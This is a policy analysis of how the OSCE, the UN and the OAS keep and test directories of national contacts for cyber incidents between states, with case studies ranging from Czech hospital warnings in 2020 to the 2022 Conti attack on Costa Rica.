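# Points-of-contact directories for cyber incidents between states, and how they are tested

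## What a contact directory is for

A points-of-contact directory is a list of officials and offices that governments can contact when a cyber incident threatens to become a dispute between states. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states in North America, Europe and Central Asia, keeps one of the two main directories for its members. The United Nations opened the other, which is global, in May 2024. Under the format the United Nations settled on in 2023, an entry gives the name of a ministry or agency, sometimes the name of a person, a telephone number, an email address and the languages in which the contact works.

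Governments built contact directories for situations roughly like this one. Hospitals in one country lose access to their patient records overnight, and technicians trace the hostile traffic to servers in a second country. Those servers could be under the control of that country's armed forces, a criminal group that rents them, or a third government that broke into them last month, and the traffic may look the same from outside in each case. Ministers want to know by morning whether to protest, retaliate or ask for help. Someone in the second country could examine the servers and perhaps switch them off, but nobody in the first country knows who that is or how to reach them.

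### Why the culprit is hard to name

Attribution, the work of finding out who is behind an attack, involves several tasks. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses the term for identifying the machine the activity came from, the person who started it, and the adversary ultimately responsible. Investigators may find the server quickly without knowing who typed the commands, or identify that person without knowing whether a government gave the order.

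Attackers try to make it hard to tell who is behind a cyber incident. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), a study of how six multilateral organisations try to build trust in this field, describes malware designed to frustrate forensic work and operators who route their commands through several intermediate servers. Some governments hire outsiders so that they can deny involvement. Intelligence services, criminals and politically motivated hackers are all active at once, so even a correct technical finding leaves the motive unclear. Investigations often take a long time, but governments are under pressure to respond from the first day.

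An attacker can also make someone else look responsible. In a false-flag operation, one actor imitates another, for instance by reusing its code, leaving comments in its language or working from its hijacked servers. In a large case reported by Coda Story, British and American intelligence agencies said that Turla, a hacking group with links to the Russian government, had used Iranian methods against targets in 35 countries, which made the attacks look Iranian. Turla broke into systems in at least 20 of those countries. A victim that acted on the first evidence would have wrongly blamed Iran.

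How common false flags are is disputed. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm Mandiant, argued that states are wary of using them because none wants every other state to start. At the same event, SC Magazine reported, a senior official of the US National Security Agency conceded that it is hard to be completely confident about who is responsible. Intelligence services also have evidence beyond the traces in the victim's computers. For that reason, The Cipher Brief suggested that some false flags are meant less to fool the services than to weaken public belief in their findings, and so the political will to respond.

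Malware that one state releases against a single target can spread by itself to countries outside the dispute, which may mistake the damage for a deliberate attack. The purpose of an intrusion can also be unclear when it has done no damage yet. A foreign foothold in a power company's network may serve espionage or prepare for a later attack, and Pleil notes that the two are difficult to tell apart.

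In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), experts from 20 states agreed that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusers should substantiate their allegations. A false-flag operation could plausibly escalate a conflict, but by Pleil's account none has done so so far. The case for contact directories therefore rests much more on a risk that officials want to keep small than on past disasters that a telephone call would have averted.

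### What a call can change

A government that knows only the address of a foreign server can infer little about who attacked it. If it has a contact in the server's country, its specialists can send the address and the times of the attack to people who can lawfully inspect the machine. Those people may find that an outsider had taken it over, and they can disconnect it and preserve its logs. Meanwhile, a diplomat can tell a counterpart that the message is a request and that no one has yet drawn a conclusion. These exchanges give a government that was about to retaliate against the wrong state a reason to wait.

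The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by experts from 25 states, describes how states should communicate about a cyber incident. The affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, which should acknowledge receipt and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. Acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with it, and sending it does not imply that the recipient is responsible. These last two points matter because an official who fears that a reply will be taken as an admission of responsibility has a good reason not to reply. The report adds that an offer of help from the state where the activity originates can reduce the risk of escalation and restore some trust.

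States need different people to discuss an affected server and to discuss intentions. A technical contact handles the systems and data, and usually sits in a cyber agency or an incident response team. Such a team, known as a CERT (computer emergency response team) or CSIRT (computer security incident response team), deals with cyber incidents for a country or an organisation. A diplomatic contact, which the OSCE calls a policy contact, handles the political side and sits in a foreign ministry or similar body. The boundary between the two is not always clear. Dominioni (2023), in *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, found no agreed definition of "technical" and also used the word for offices with legal expertise, such as a police cybercrime unit.

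A point of contact is any official or office that a state names to receive calls and messages from other states about cyber incidents. A directory lists these contacts and their details. In a network, the contacts also meet, train or share a platform, although Dominioni observes that officials often use "directory" and "network" interchangeably.

### An address, and little else

A government can use a directory to find out whom to call, but the directory cannot make that person believe the caller, and a government that ordered an attack can deny it. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (2023), an analysis from a Russian research institute, describes an exchange that goes smoothly between friendly states but runs into trouble almost everywhere else. The caller may be unable to share the data supporting its request. The recipient may dispute the facts, or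 ignore the message and point out that the norms on cyber conduct are voluntary. A state that distrusts its neighbour deeply enough may accuse it publicly without using the directory first.

Under the terms states agreed for the global directory, published by the United Nations, each state decides how to respond to a message and what to include in its reply. The nearest thing to a duty to answer is 2021 guidance that a notified state should acknowledge receipt, but that guidance explains a voluntary norm. According to United Nations experts, a state that needs help would benefit from knowing whom to contact and through which channel, but the state it asks is not expected to guarantee a result.

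The benefit is therefore narrow. A directory helps most when the contacted state is innocent, or never intended the harm, and would gladly show this if asked. That may describe a fair share of the dangerous cases, because directories are meant to reduce the danger of states misreading an incident.

### A confidence-building measure that can be tested

Diplomats class the directories as confidence-building measures (CBMs), voluntary steps that lower the risk of conflict by making states more open, predictable or reachable. The idea comes from the Cold War. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 to reduce the risk of an accident or miscalculation starting a nuclear war. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was the first formal text to set out the aims of such measures. CBMs are not legally binding, and they cannot stop a war that a government wants.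 Pleil argues that states often honour them anyway because breaking a public promise damages their reputation and other states' trust in them.

Many of the older confidence-building measures (CBMs) included verification, such as base inspections and aerial photography. Cyber capabilities are hard to verify because anyone can copy malware in seconds, states have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, and an inspector would need access to the systems whose weaknesses a government most wants to hide. Cyber CBMs therefore rely on voluntary information-sharing and cooperation instead of verification.

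Outsiders can partly monitor a contact directory, since they can see whether a state has named somebody. Pleil finds that measures with a concrete product like this are easier to monitor. But the listed official may have since left the post, and the only way to find out is to write to the contact.

A ping test sends a message to every contact in a directory to see who confirms receipt within a set time. The term comes from computing, where a ping is a tiny packet of data that one machine sends to another to time the reply. The design that the United Nations published in 2023 calls for a test every six months and gives contacts 48 hours to reply. The OSCE runs communication checks, which range from confirming contact details to responding to an invented incident.

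The usual measure of success is the response rate, the share of those tested who answer in time. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts contacts or states. If ten states each name a diplomatic and a technical contact, and only the technical contacts reply, the response rate is 50 per cent of contacts, but 100 per cent of states if one reply per state is enough. A high rate on either count shows that messages arrive and that somebody reads them. A ping test measures only whether contacts confirm a routine email within, say, two days, which is much easier than answering a call at three in the morning about a failing power grid.

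### How the idea reached the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first took up the security of information technology in 1998. From 2004 it assigned the subject to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), panels with members from a limited number of states. Their reports could make recommendations but could not bind states. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count six of these groups, four of which reached consensus. According to a fact sheet from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the first group's 15 members considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, and they ended without an agreed report.

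National points of contact entered the discussion in 2013. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2013), experts from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States, warned that the spread of sophisticated attack tools could increase the risk of "mistaken attribution and unintended escalation". Among other remedies, they suggested that states consider exchanging information on national points of contact to improve their existing channels for managing a crisis. They did not specify what sort of official a contact should be or propose a common list. They dealt separately with communication between national response teams, which they hoped would support dialogue at the political level.

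The 2015 United Nations report filled both gaps left by the previous group two years earlier. It recommended that states identify contacts "at the policy and technical levels" for serious incidents and create a directory of them. The experts also urged each state to set up a national response team or designate an organisation for that role. The two recommendations are related because a state without such a team has no obvious technical contact to name.

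All of this was the work of at most 20 governments. The General Assembly then created a working group open to every member state, which met from 2019 to 2021 and was the first dedicated UN forum on the subject for all states. In the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group on Developments in the Field* (2021), states concluded that naming a contact is a confidence-building measure in itself, helps them carry out other measures, and is "invaluable in times of crisis". They recommended that states without a contact consider nominating one at the technical, policy and diplomatic levels, with allowance for differences in capacity. They only encouraged one another to keep considering how a worldwide directory might work.

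The last expert group finished its report two months later and went into more practical detail. It advised states to appoint dedicated contacts and to define their roles and how ready they must be. It also suggested standard message templates that cover technical data and the nature of the request, but are flexible enough to use when some of the information is missing, as it will be in the first hours of an incident. To lay the groundwork for a global directory, the group proposed that the Secretary-General help states exchange lessons from existing regional contact networks.

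The recommendations had grown more precise with each report, but none was binding. A second open-ended group, the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) of 2021 to 2025, chaired by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, agreed in 2022 to create the directory, which UNODA runs. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) dates its official launch to 9 May 2024, almost eleven years after the experts had first suggested that states exchange contacts. By then, the OSCE's members had for years been naming contacts and testing whether they answered, under a measure called OSCE CBM 8. When the OEWG's mandate ended, states moved the wider discussion to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026.

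## The OSCE network and its communication checks

OSCE members began drafting cyber confidence-building measures in 2012 and adopted the first eleven on 3 December 2013. The measures are meant to reduce the risks of "misperception, escalation, and conflict" that information technology can create between states (OSCE, 2013). Members adopted five more in 2016. Pleil reports that a year later they decided to add no others for the time being and to concentrate on using the sixteen they had. OSCE CBM 8, from the first set, created the contact network. Some practitioners consider it the most important of the sixteen because several of the others are of little use to a government without a contact to call.

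### What OSCE CBM 8 asks of states

Under the measure, as the OSCE (2016) reprinted it with the second set, each state will nominate a contact point for communication and dialogue on cyber security. States will also supply contact details for the official bodies that already manage incidents, so that specialists in different countries can speak directly. They will update the information every year and report any change within thirty days. They will also arrange rapid communication "at policy levels of authority", so that concerns can reach the people responsible for national security.

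The last request in OSCE CBM 8 goes furthest, because it concerns what happens inside a government after the call arrives. A diplomat may answer promptly at night and still have no way to reach a minister until morning. The measure lets each state decide how to arrange this, and a directory entry does not show whether a state has done so.

The thirty-day rule is stricter than the yearly update, but a state can follow it and still leave a wrong entry in the directory for a month. If an official leaves on 1 March, the state has until the end of the month to tell the others. A foreign government that calls in the meantime may get no answer.

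All 57 states have made a political commitment to the measures, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, but the Secretariat in Vienna cannot compel them to name a contact. Under the 2016 decision, its Transnational Threats Department helps states with the measures "upon request and within available resources". This wording has affected how the network pays for its activities.

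### The list and the platform that holds it

A state may list a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. According to an OSCE (2022) statement to the United Nations, states provide the details on a password-protected platform, and the Secretariat maintains the database and makes sure states receive their logins. In the Secretariat's experience, officials feel confident enough on a closed platform to share personal contact details. Those details matter because an incident may well begin outside office hours.

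The platform is POLIS, an OSCE website for sharing knowledge and training, which includes a workspace for cyber security. States can post their cyber strategies and laws there for other members. It held more than 200 such documents by 2019, but Pleil finds that states have used it somewhat less in recent years. Infrequent use could delay an emergency call, because an official who has not logged in for a year may need a new password to look up the number. The contacts also have an email list, which the OSCE (2016) includes among the established ways for states to reach each other.

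In 2015, about 60 per cent of members, or some 34 states, had named a contact. By 2020, 56 of 57 had done so, a rise that the Secretariat attributes to its own outreach and training. Pleil found at the end of 2025 that all but one member had shared at least one contact, the same total as in 2020.

Similar percentages in OSCE publications instead give the share of states that use at least one of the sixteen measures. In a booklet marking ten years of the measures, the OSCE reported that this share had risen from 61 per cent in 2015 to 90 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2022. Radicevic (2018), in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*, gave a comparable figure of 91 per cent, but added that, on average, each measure was used by only about 40 per cent of states. Naming a contact, under OSCE CBM 8, is among the easiest ways to be counted, and Pleil thinks that this measure probably accounts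 for most of the 98 per cent.

The total of 56 includes every state that has named at least one contact of either kind, as an OSCE official explained at the OSCE's annual meeting of contacts in 2024. It does not show how many states have listed only their response team. A foreign ministry that wants to ask such a state about its intentions has to start with a technician who may have no authority to discuss them.

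### How a communication check works

The Secretariat ran its first communication check in November 2016 and now usually holds two a year. In the simplest kind, the Secretariat asks contacts to confirm that their details are correct, and Pleil reports that they have 24 hours to reply. That is half the time the United Nations allows in its ping tests. If nobody replies, the Secretariat knows which entry to look into.

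The harder checks are short exercises in which contacts have 48 hours to respond to a fictional cross-border incident, often with complications. They work through POLIS and use standard message templates. According to the OSCE booklet, some scenarios require contacts from different states to work together, and others encourage a contact to coordinate with agencies at home. A diplomat who doesn't know anyone in the national response team will find this out during the exercise rather than during a real incident, when the delay could do harm.

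Confirming contact details or answering a ping test shows little more than that messages arrive. Completing an exercise requires a contact to understand a request, find the right colleagues and agree on an answer with them, which is much closer to the work of a real incident. A state could do well on one kind of check and badly on the other, so a single response rate covering both would be hard to interpret.

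Detailed results appear to be public only for the first check. In an infographic about 2016, the OSCE reported that 48 states responded. The fastest replied in six minutes, and the median response time was 14 hours and 11 minutes.

The 48 states that answered make up 84 per cent of the membership. The response rate among states that were tested may have been higher, because some of the other nine may not yet have named a contact. Half of the states that answered took more than 14 hours, and this median presumably excludes the nine that did not answer. Radicevic argues that the first few hours of an incident matter most and are also when confusion and wrong accusations are most likely. By that standard, a typical reply in 2016 would have come too late to influence the first decisions.

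There are reasons not to read too much into this. It was the first attempt, and a contact who recognises a routine check has little reason to interrupt a meeting for it. In a crisis the caller would presumably telephone repeatedly. Responses could also be slower in a real case, for instance on a public holiday or when the contact's own systems are under attack. The 24-hour limit does not help to settle whether real responses would be faster or slower, since a contact who answers in the twenty-third hour passes.

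Very little public information shows whether response times have improved since 2016. The Secretariat reports participation and response times to the members in anonymised form, partly at meetings of the Informal Working Group, where the members' cyber diplomats and experts discuss the measures. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Pleil's summary that there is a "good response rate overall". She does not give a percentage or specify whether the rate counts states or individual contacts.

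Anonymity spares a government embarrassment when it fails a check, and may make it more willing to take part in the next one and admit that its entry was wrong. But a ministry that worries about a particular neighbour cannot learn from an anonymised report whether that neighbour's contact replied, which is what it would most want to know. Anonymity also reduces the pressure on a state to reply, because the other members cannot see that it failed to. The OSCE could publish the overall response rate and median response time after each check without identifying any state, and it did roughly that in 2016.

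### A separate channel with a similar name

The OSCE also has a Communications Network, which is older than its network of cyber contacts and works differently. The Netherlands established it in 1992, and governments use it to exchange formal messages under arms control agreements and to submit yearly information about their armed forces. The OSCE's *Communications Network* describes around 150 stations in almost all members' capitals. Each has a computer and a device that encrypts all traffic to and from the servers in Vienna. The stations are in foreign, defence or digital ministries, or in agencies that verify military agreements. The system is available day and night. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre runs it, while the Transnational Threats Department maintains the list of cyber contacts.

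The contact list gives a government contact details, but the government must then phone or email. The Communications Network carries the message over a protected line, which gives the recipient better grounds for believing that it comes from another government. That is hard to judge from a stranger's phone call. But the network's station may be in the defence ministry and the cyber contact in an agency elsewhere. Somebody at the station then has to notice the message and pass it on, and nobody may be watching the screen even though the system is available at all hours.

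The OSCE took four years to open its existing Communications Network to cyber messages. CBM 10, adopted in 2013, named the network as a possible channel, subject to a further decision. The members approved its use in 2017 after long consultations. In a 2018 infographic, the OSCE still described the network as "being adapted" for cyber incidents. Pleil finds that states now use it mainly to circulate threat reports and that the number of connected states is growing.

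The message templates come from OSCE CBM 13, a measure added in 2016 on protected channels and the handling of requests between states. Since 2018 the OSCE has invited members to "adopt" a measure and work out how to apply it, and the United States adopted CBM 13. This led to nine standard templates that cover reporting an incident, asking for information, expressing concern and seeking consultations.

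Standard forms help recipients tell these messages apart. In the first hours of an incident, officials write quickly, often in a second language, and the recipient may mistake a clumsy question for an accusation. A template for requesting information makes clear that the sender has not yet reached a conclusion, and a government that wants to protest can choose a different template. Tired officials can also use the form to check which facts the other side will need.

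A separate measure, OSCE CBM 3, provides for consultations, so that a state that suspects another member can talk to that member before accusing it in public. Radicevic presents CBM 3 as part of a single mechanism with OSCE CBM 8, which provides for the people who hold the consultations, and OSCE CBM 13, which provides for secure means of communication.

In his example, a large attack hits State A's energy infrastructure, and the state's technical contact sees an unusual amount of traffic from State B. Officials in State A are likely to assume that State B attacked them or hired somebody to do it. They can first compare the attack with what State B has told other members about its cyber capabilities and policies. If the two do not match, it becomes more likely that an outsider routed the traffic through State B or acted there without its government's knowledge. Meanwhile, the contacts on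 both sides exchange information, ask for help and plan a joint response.

The comparison is the weak point in this example because it depends on State B having described its capabilities honestly. States are secretive about offensive tools, so a mismatch may mean only that State B left something out. The exchange between the contacts is more useful because it can produce new evidence, such as the logs of the machine that sent the traffic.

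Germany and Switzerland, the adopters of OSCE CBM 3, have since written procedures for requesting information and consultations. The OSCE tested them in 2024 in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through a scenario. It ran a second exercise in 2025 that also involved the contacts, the Communications Network and the templates. Pleil reports that participating states engaged constructively in the first exercise, and that no state had yet used OSCE CBM 3 in a real case.

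### From a list to a working community

Since January 2019, the OSCE has run a project based on the idea that officials are more likely to trust a late-night call from someone they know. It is due to end in December 2026. Cybil Portal's *OSCE CBM8 Crisis Prevention and Communications Network*, an entry in an online register of cyber assistance projects, sets out the original plan, which the Dutch foreign ministry coordinated. The Secretariat would bring the contacts together at expert meetings, hold communication checks more often and widen their scope. It would also arrange visits between pairs of states that are not political allies, an idea taken from older military confidence-building measures.

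The contacts first met in Vienna in July 2019. They got to know each other and heard lectures, including one on national cyber strategies by two experts from ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that works on cyber diplomacy. The OSCE calls the meetings annual, but the one in June 2026 was the sixth. Yearly meetings would have reached the eighth by then, so the contacts missed two years, probably because of the pandemic.

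The meetings have also linked the regional network with the global one. At the 2023 meeting, an official from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, briefed the contacts on the negotiations over the UN directory (OSCE, 2023). The Secretariat later forwarded UNODA's call for nominations to every OSCE contact.

The OSCE has published attendance figures for the last three meetings:

| Meeting in Vienna | People | States | Donors |
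|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 June 2024 | 86 | 51 | Netherlands, United States |
| 23 June 2025 | 69 | 41 | Germany, Netherlands |
| 1 and 3 June 2026 | 63 | 41 | Germany, Netherlands, United States |

Ten fewer states sent someone in 2026 than in 2024, and attendance fell by about a quarter. The OSCE gives no reason. The shorter programme may have played a part, since officials are less likely to travel far for one day than for three. Fewer attendees need not mean fewer working contacts, but the decline is odd for a project meant to bring contacts together.

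Nearly half of the 41 states at the 2026 meeting did not send both a diplomat and a technician. If they all had, at least 82 people would have attended. Only 63 did, so at least 19 states sent just one person. The OSCE had devoted the previous year's meeting to "bridging the gap between policy and technical communities".

Study visits give smaller groups more time together. The OSCE describes a five-day visit to the Netherlands during which diplomatic and technical contacts from Eastern Europe, South-Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus toured ministries and private companies, attended a workshop on attributing cyber operations, and practised working out diplomatic responses to an incident. One participant, from the foreign ministry of Bosnia and Herzegovina, had only just joined the network. New people join all the time, and each has to build relationships that a predecessor may have taken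 years to form. Online sessions with experts keep the contacts in touch between visits and meetings.

Donor states, most prominently the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, pay for all this through voluntary contributions. This funding has let the work continue when the OSCE's own finances were in trouble. But the activities that turn the list into a network depend on a few governments renewing their support, and the current project has only weeks left.

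OSCE publications differ on how far the project has succeeded. In its 2023 anniversary booklet, the OSCE claimed that it had already turned a list of names into a community. At the 2024 meeting, Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, called the network a "living community" and "not simply a virtual phonebook". But on the project's own page, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE still describes this transformation as a goal and concedes that the network has "significant untapped potential". The page is more believable, because an organisation has reason to praise its work at an anniversary but little reason to understate a long-running project's achievements, unless it is asking for more money.

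The programme for June 2026 supports the same conclusion. Contacts discussed how to develop and use the Communications Network, communicate more with each other and, according to the OSCE, "increase awareness of existing mechanisms". Nearly ten years after the first communication check, some people who might need these tools evidently did not know enough about them. The OSCE (2026) separately reported that guests at the opening session included officials from Australia, Japan, South Korea and Thailand, as well as from the African Union, the European Union and the Organization of American States. Other regions apparently still consider the OSCE's experience worth studying.

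### What the war in Ukraine changed

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the OSCE, so after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 the network covered states at war with each other as well as neighbours that distrusted each other. At the OSCE's cyber conference that year, Polish foreign minister Zbigniew Rau, who then chaired the organisation, called malicious cyber activity "an integral part of the Russian aggression against Ukraine", the OSCE reported. Members also failed to agree on a regular budget for 2022. The last budget was approved in August 2021, six months before the invasion, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2026).

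The list seems to have survived intact. It covered 56 states in both 2020 and 2023, and only one member was missing at the end of 2025. At least one of Russia and Ukraine must therefore have a listed contact, and probably both do. The communication checks also continued, and the Informal Working Group has kept meeting regularly. At the United Nations in March 2022, about five weeks into the invasion, several states, including Russia and Switzerland, praised regional contact arrangements. Their examples included the OSCE's regular checks, but it is unclear from the summary in Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* which state mentioned which arrangement.

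The fall in attendance is weak evidence of damage from the war. Fifty-one states attended the 2024 meeting, more than two years into the fighting, and attendance fell only afterwards. The OSCE's notices do not list the states that attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russian contacts came to any of these meetings.

A change in the study visits may be more revealing. The 2019 plan called for bilateral visits between states that were not allies, and Pleil reports that some took place. The project page now lists visits by groups of states and does not mention that aim. The OSCE has not explained the change, and group visits may cost less per person. But of everything in the plan, visits between non-allied states best matched the network's purpose, and the war must have made them harder to arrange.

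Nobody had used the consultation procedure by the end of 2025, although almost four years of war in Europe, with cyber operations throughout, had given members many occasions to suspect one another. This is partly because the procedure was new. Radicevic gives a more basic reason, which is that confidence-building measures cannot stop a deliberate attack. Ukraine, for example, has little reason to ask Russia whether an operation against its power grid was a misunderstanding.

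Other members have more use for a contact during the war, because malware can spread beyond its target and outsiders can exploit the tension by imitating either side. Germany has used the network since May 2022 to tell other members about serious incidents. Such warnings are valuable, but sending them requires much less trust than asking a suspected attacker for an explanation.

It is not publicly known whether Russian and Western contacts still answer each other, and the OSCE may not know either. The network's manager told the United Nations in March 2024 that contacts do not usually inform the Secretariat when they get in touch with one another (OSCE, 2024). The manager had been pleased to hear Kazakhstan and France describe one such exchange at that session.

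## Real incidents in which regional contacts were used

Exchanges between contacts become public only when a participating government describes them, which has rarely happened. The public record consists mainly of three cases from the OSCE region and one from the Americas, where the Organization of American States (OAS) keeps its own directory.

| Case | Who contacted whom | Subject | Known result |
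|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2020 | Czech Republic to other OSCE members | Attacks on hospitals | None published |
| Germany, since May 2022 | Germany to other OSCE members | Major incidents, including one at Südwestfalen-IT in 2023 | None published |
| Kazakhstan, by March 2024 | Kazakhstan to one unnamed state | Request for information about an incident | Kazakhstan reached the other state |
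| Costa Rica, 2022 | Not public | Conti ransomware attack | None published |

None of the public accounts of these cases gives the contact's reply time or specifies whether the message went to a diplomatic or a technical contact.

### Warnings about hospitals and town halls

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the university hospital in the Czech city of Brno was hit by ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, covers the attack in its incident database. Its entry, *Brno University Hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, lists press reports from 13 March and an order that the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, sent to selected healthcare bodies on 22 March. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2020), issued on 16 April under the country's cyber security law, gave formal notice of an extensive campaign of attacks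 on Czech computer systems.

Pleil reports that during the pandemic the Czech government also used the OSCE network to warn other members about malicious activity against hospitals. She does not date the message, but it was probably sent in the same weeks. On 17 April Reuters reported that the Czech Republic had warned its international allies a day earlier of an imminent wave of attacks on hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The word "allies" fits the European Union and NATO better than the OSCE, which includes Russia and Belarus, so the government may have sent more than one warning.

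The night after that warning, the university hospital in Ostrava stopped an attack on one of its servers. This does not show that the contacts worked, because Ostrava is in the Czech Republic and the hospital needed no foreign ministry to pass the warning on. The hospital also told Reuters that its staff had often stopped similar attacks, and NÚKIB could not immediately confirm the incident.

A fairer test of the OSCE message would be whether it led a hospital in another country to strengthen its defences, and nobody has published an example. Bloomberg reported the Czech warning on 16 April, the day NÚKIB issued it. A foreign contact who opened an email the next morning would have learned little from it unless it contained technical details missing from the press reports, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.

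According to Pleil, Germany has sent warnings more regularly since May 2022, citing "heightened geopolitical tensions in the OSCE area." The only incident she names is the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local governments in North Rhine-Westphalia. The Record's *Massive ransomware attack hinders services in 70 German municipalities* reports that an unknown group encrypted the company's servers early on a Monday. To stop the malware from spreading, the company cut off access for more than 70 municipalities, and nearly every town hall in the region lost services.

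Although this attack did not obviously concern other states, when town halls across a region of a NATO member stop working during a war in Europe, foreign governments may wonder whether another state is responsible and how Germany will respond. Germany could answer both questions with a short message describing the incident as ransomware and saying that it is not accusing any government. The text of Germany's message is not public, so it is unknown whether the message did this.

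It is also unclear from Pleil's account who received the German messages. If they go to every contact on the list, they presumably reach Russian officials too. Germany would then be showing a rival what it knows about an incident and how seriously it takes it, which is close to what the designers of confidence-building measures intended. If Germany sends them only to governments it trusts, they are more like the threat reports that friendly response teams exchange every day.

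### A request from Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's case is the only one in which a state is known to have asked another for information. Its delegate told the United Nations on 7 March 2024 that Kazakhstan had used the OSCE's portal for contacts to reach representatives of another state and request information about a cyber incident. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024) transcribes the session.

The delegate gave no date, did not name the other state, and did not describe the incident. The delegate praised the approach for helping "quick coordination" but gave no response time and did not mention whether the other state supplied the information. Pleil writes that Kazakhstan made the request during an incident, but in the transcript the delegate says only that the request was about an incident, so Kazakhstan could have sent it weeks after the damage was done.

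The other state may have been France, which also described an exchange at that session, according to the OSCE network manager. If the two delegates meant the same exchange, the request went to a government with which Kazakhstan has ordinary working relations.

The reason for the request matters more than its speed. Kazakhstan may have traced hostile traffic to a server in the other country and wanted someone to examine it, which is the situation contact directories were built for. Or it may have wanted to learn from the other state's earlier experience of the same attack. The second kind of request is useful, but it involves no suspicion of the other state, so it does not test whether a contact can reduce suspicion.

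### How the OAS directory works

The OAS has 35 member states in the Americas and the Caribbean, although Cuba does not currently take part. Under OAS CBM 2, adopted in 2018, each state names a contact at the political level to discuss the implications of cyber threats in the region. Under OAS CBM 3, adopted in 2019, each state is also asked to name a contact in its foreign ministry. According to Pleil, CBM 3 was meant to give diplomats a larger part in cyber security, which governments in the region had treated as a technical matter.

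Neither measure covers technical contacts, so the OAS directory is narrower than the OSCE's, which lists both diplomats and technicians. Response teams in the region have a separate network, CSIRTAmericas, which Canada and the United States help to fund.

By 2025 the directory held 84 contacts, which Pleil describes as near-universal participation. Of these, 22 worked in foreign ministries, so at least 12 of the 34 active members have no listed contact in their foreign ministry. A neighbour that wants to discuss a suspected attack with one of those governments has to start with an official in another ministry or agency.

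The secretariat of the Inter-American Committee against Terrorism (CICTE), an OAS body, maintains the directory, and since 2021 has kept it on a secure website that only the nominated contacts can open. Each entry lists the contact's country, name, position, institution and email address, and whether the person is a cyber policy or a foreign affairs contact. Pleil does not mention a telephone number. If there is none, an official who needs an answer at night has to find the number elsewhere.

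In a 2019 procedure, the OAS also set out what the two officials should say to each other. The caller looks up the contact for the state whose territory the activity comes from, telephones or emails, and gives a name and affiliation. The caller then states that this is an inquiry under OAS CBM 2 and that the recipient is the listed contact. After describing the incident, the caller asks for more information, leaves contact details and explains how urgent the matter is.

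The recipient can answer at once or promise to look into the matter. A recipient who promises to look into it takes down the caller's details and, where appropriate, estimates when an answer will come. Before answering, the recipient should consult colleagues in government and private companies. The procedure advises governments to consider setting up a group in advance for these consultations, so that the contact knows whom to ask.

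A caller who says that the call is an OAS CBM 2 inquiry tells the recipient how to understand it. OAS members agree with the UN experts that such a call is not an accusation, but add that it shows the calling state thinks the incident may affect its national security. An official who knows both points can take the matter seriously without becoming defensive. The procedure sets no deadline, and a recipient can follow most of it by promising to look into the matter, even without ever calling back.

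CICTE tested the contacts with an invented crisis at a meeting in 2019 and has since run regular ping tests. It reports consistently high response rates, according to Pleil, who cites a 2023 paper by Colombia and gives no percentage. CICTE also gives the contacts priority over other officials for places on its training courses. It has planned information sessions on the OAS confidence-building measures (CBMs), starting with CBMs 2 and 3.

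Chile has given the fullest description of what the contacts do. In its account, which Pleil quotes, they coordinate positions for international meetings, arrange training and technical help, answer queries from other states and request information about cyberattacks. Most of this is ordinary diplomatic work that keeps the contacts in touch with each other, which should help in an emergency, but Chile does not describe asking another state about a particular attack.

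### The Conti attack on Costa Rica

Accounts of the OAS directory usually mention the attack on Costa Rica that began on 17 April 2022. Conti, a Russian ransomware gang, broke into the finance ministry and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. The attacks lasted more than two months and targeted over 30 ministries, according to AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*. Trade stopped, public employees went without pay, and hospitals and clinics cancelled thousands of appointments. The attacks cost about $30 million a day. *Trust Networks* (Badano, 2024) notes that Costa Rica was the first country in the region to declare a national emergency over a cyberattack.

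The attack came at a bad time for a system that depends on named officials. Jorge Mora, the senior official for digital governance, had three weeks left in the job when it began, Americas Quarterly reported. The newly elected government was barely speaking to the outgoing one, and the ministries had already allocated all their money. Even if Costa Rica's contacts answered every message, they were working for a government that was about to leave office.

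Pleil presents the Conti attack as a notable example of how the OAS contacts work in an incident. She cites a 2024 paper in which seven Latin American governments, not including Costa Rica, called the attack a turning point for regional cooperation because it showed how much depends on sharing information in time. They could equally have drawn that lesson from information that arrived late, and Pleil does not show that any official used the directory.

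The help that Costa Rica received is better documented. Conti tried to break into another public body almost every day between 18 April and 2 May, according to a timeline that Mora shared with Q Costa Rica. He said the United States, Spain and private companies supplied software and indicators of compromise (technical traces that let defenders recognise an attacker), and that these "blocked Conti a lot". CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* also lists Israel and Microsoft as helpers. The United States sent a team of FBI ransomware specialists and later gave $25 million, The Record reported.

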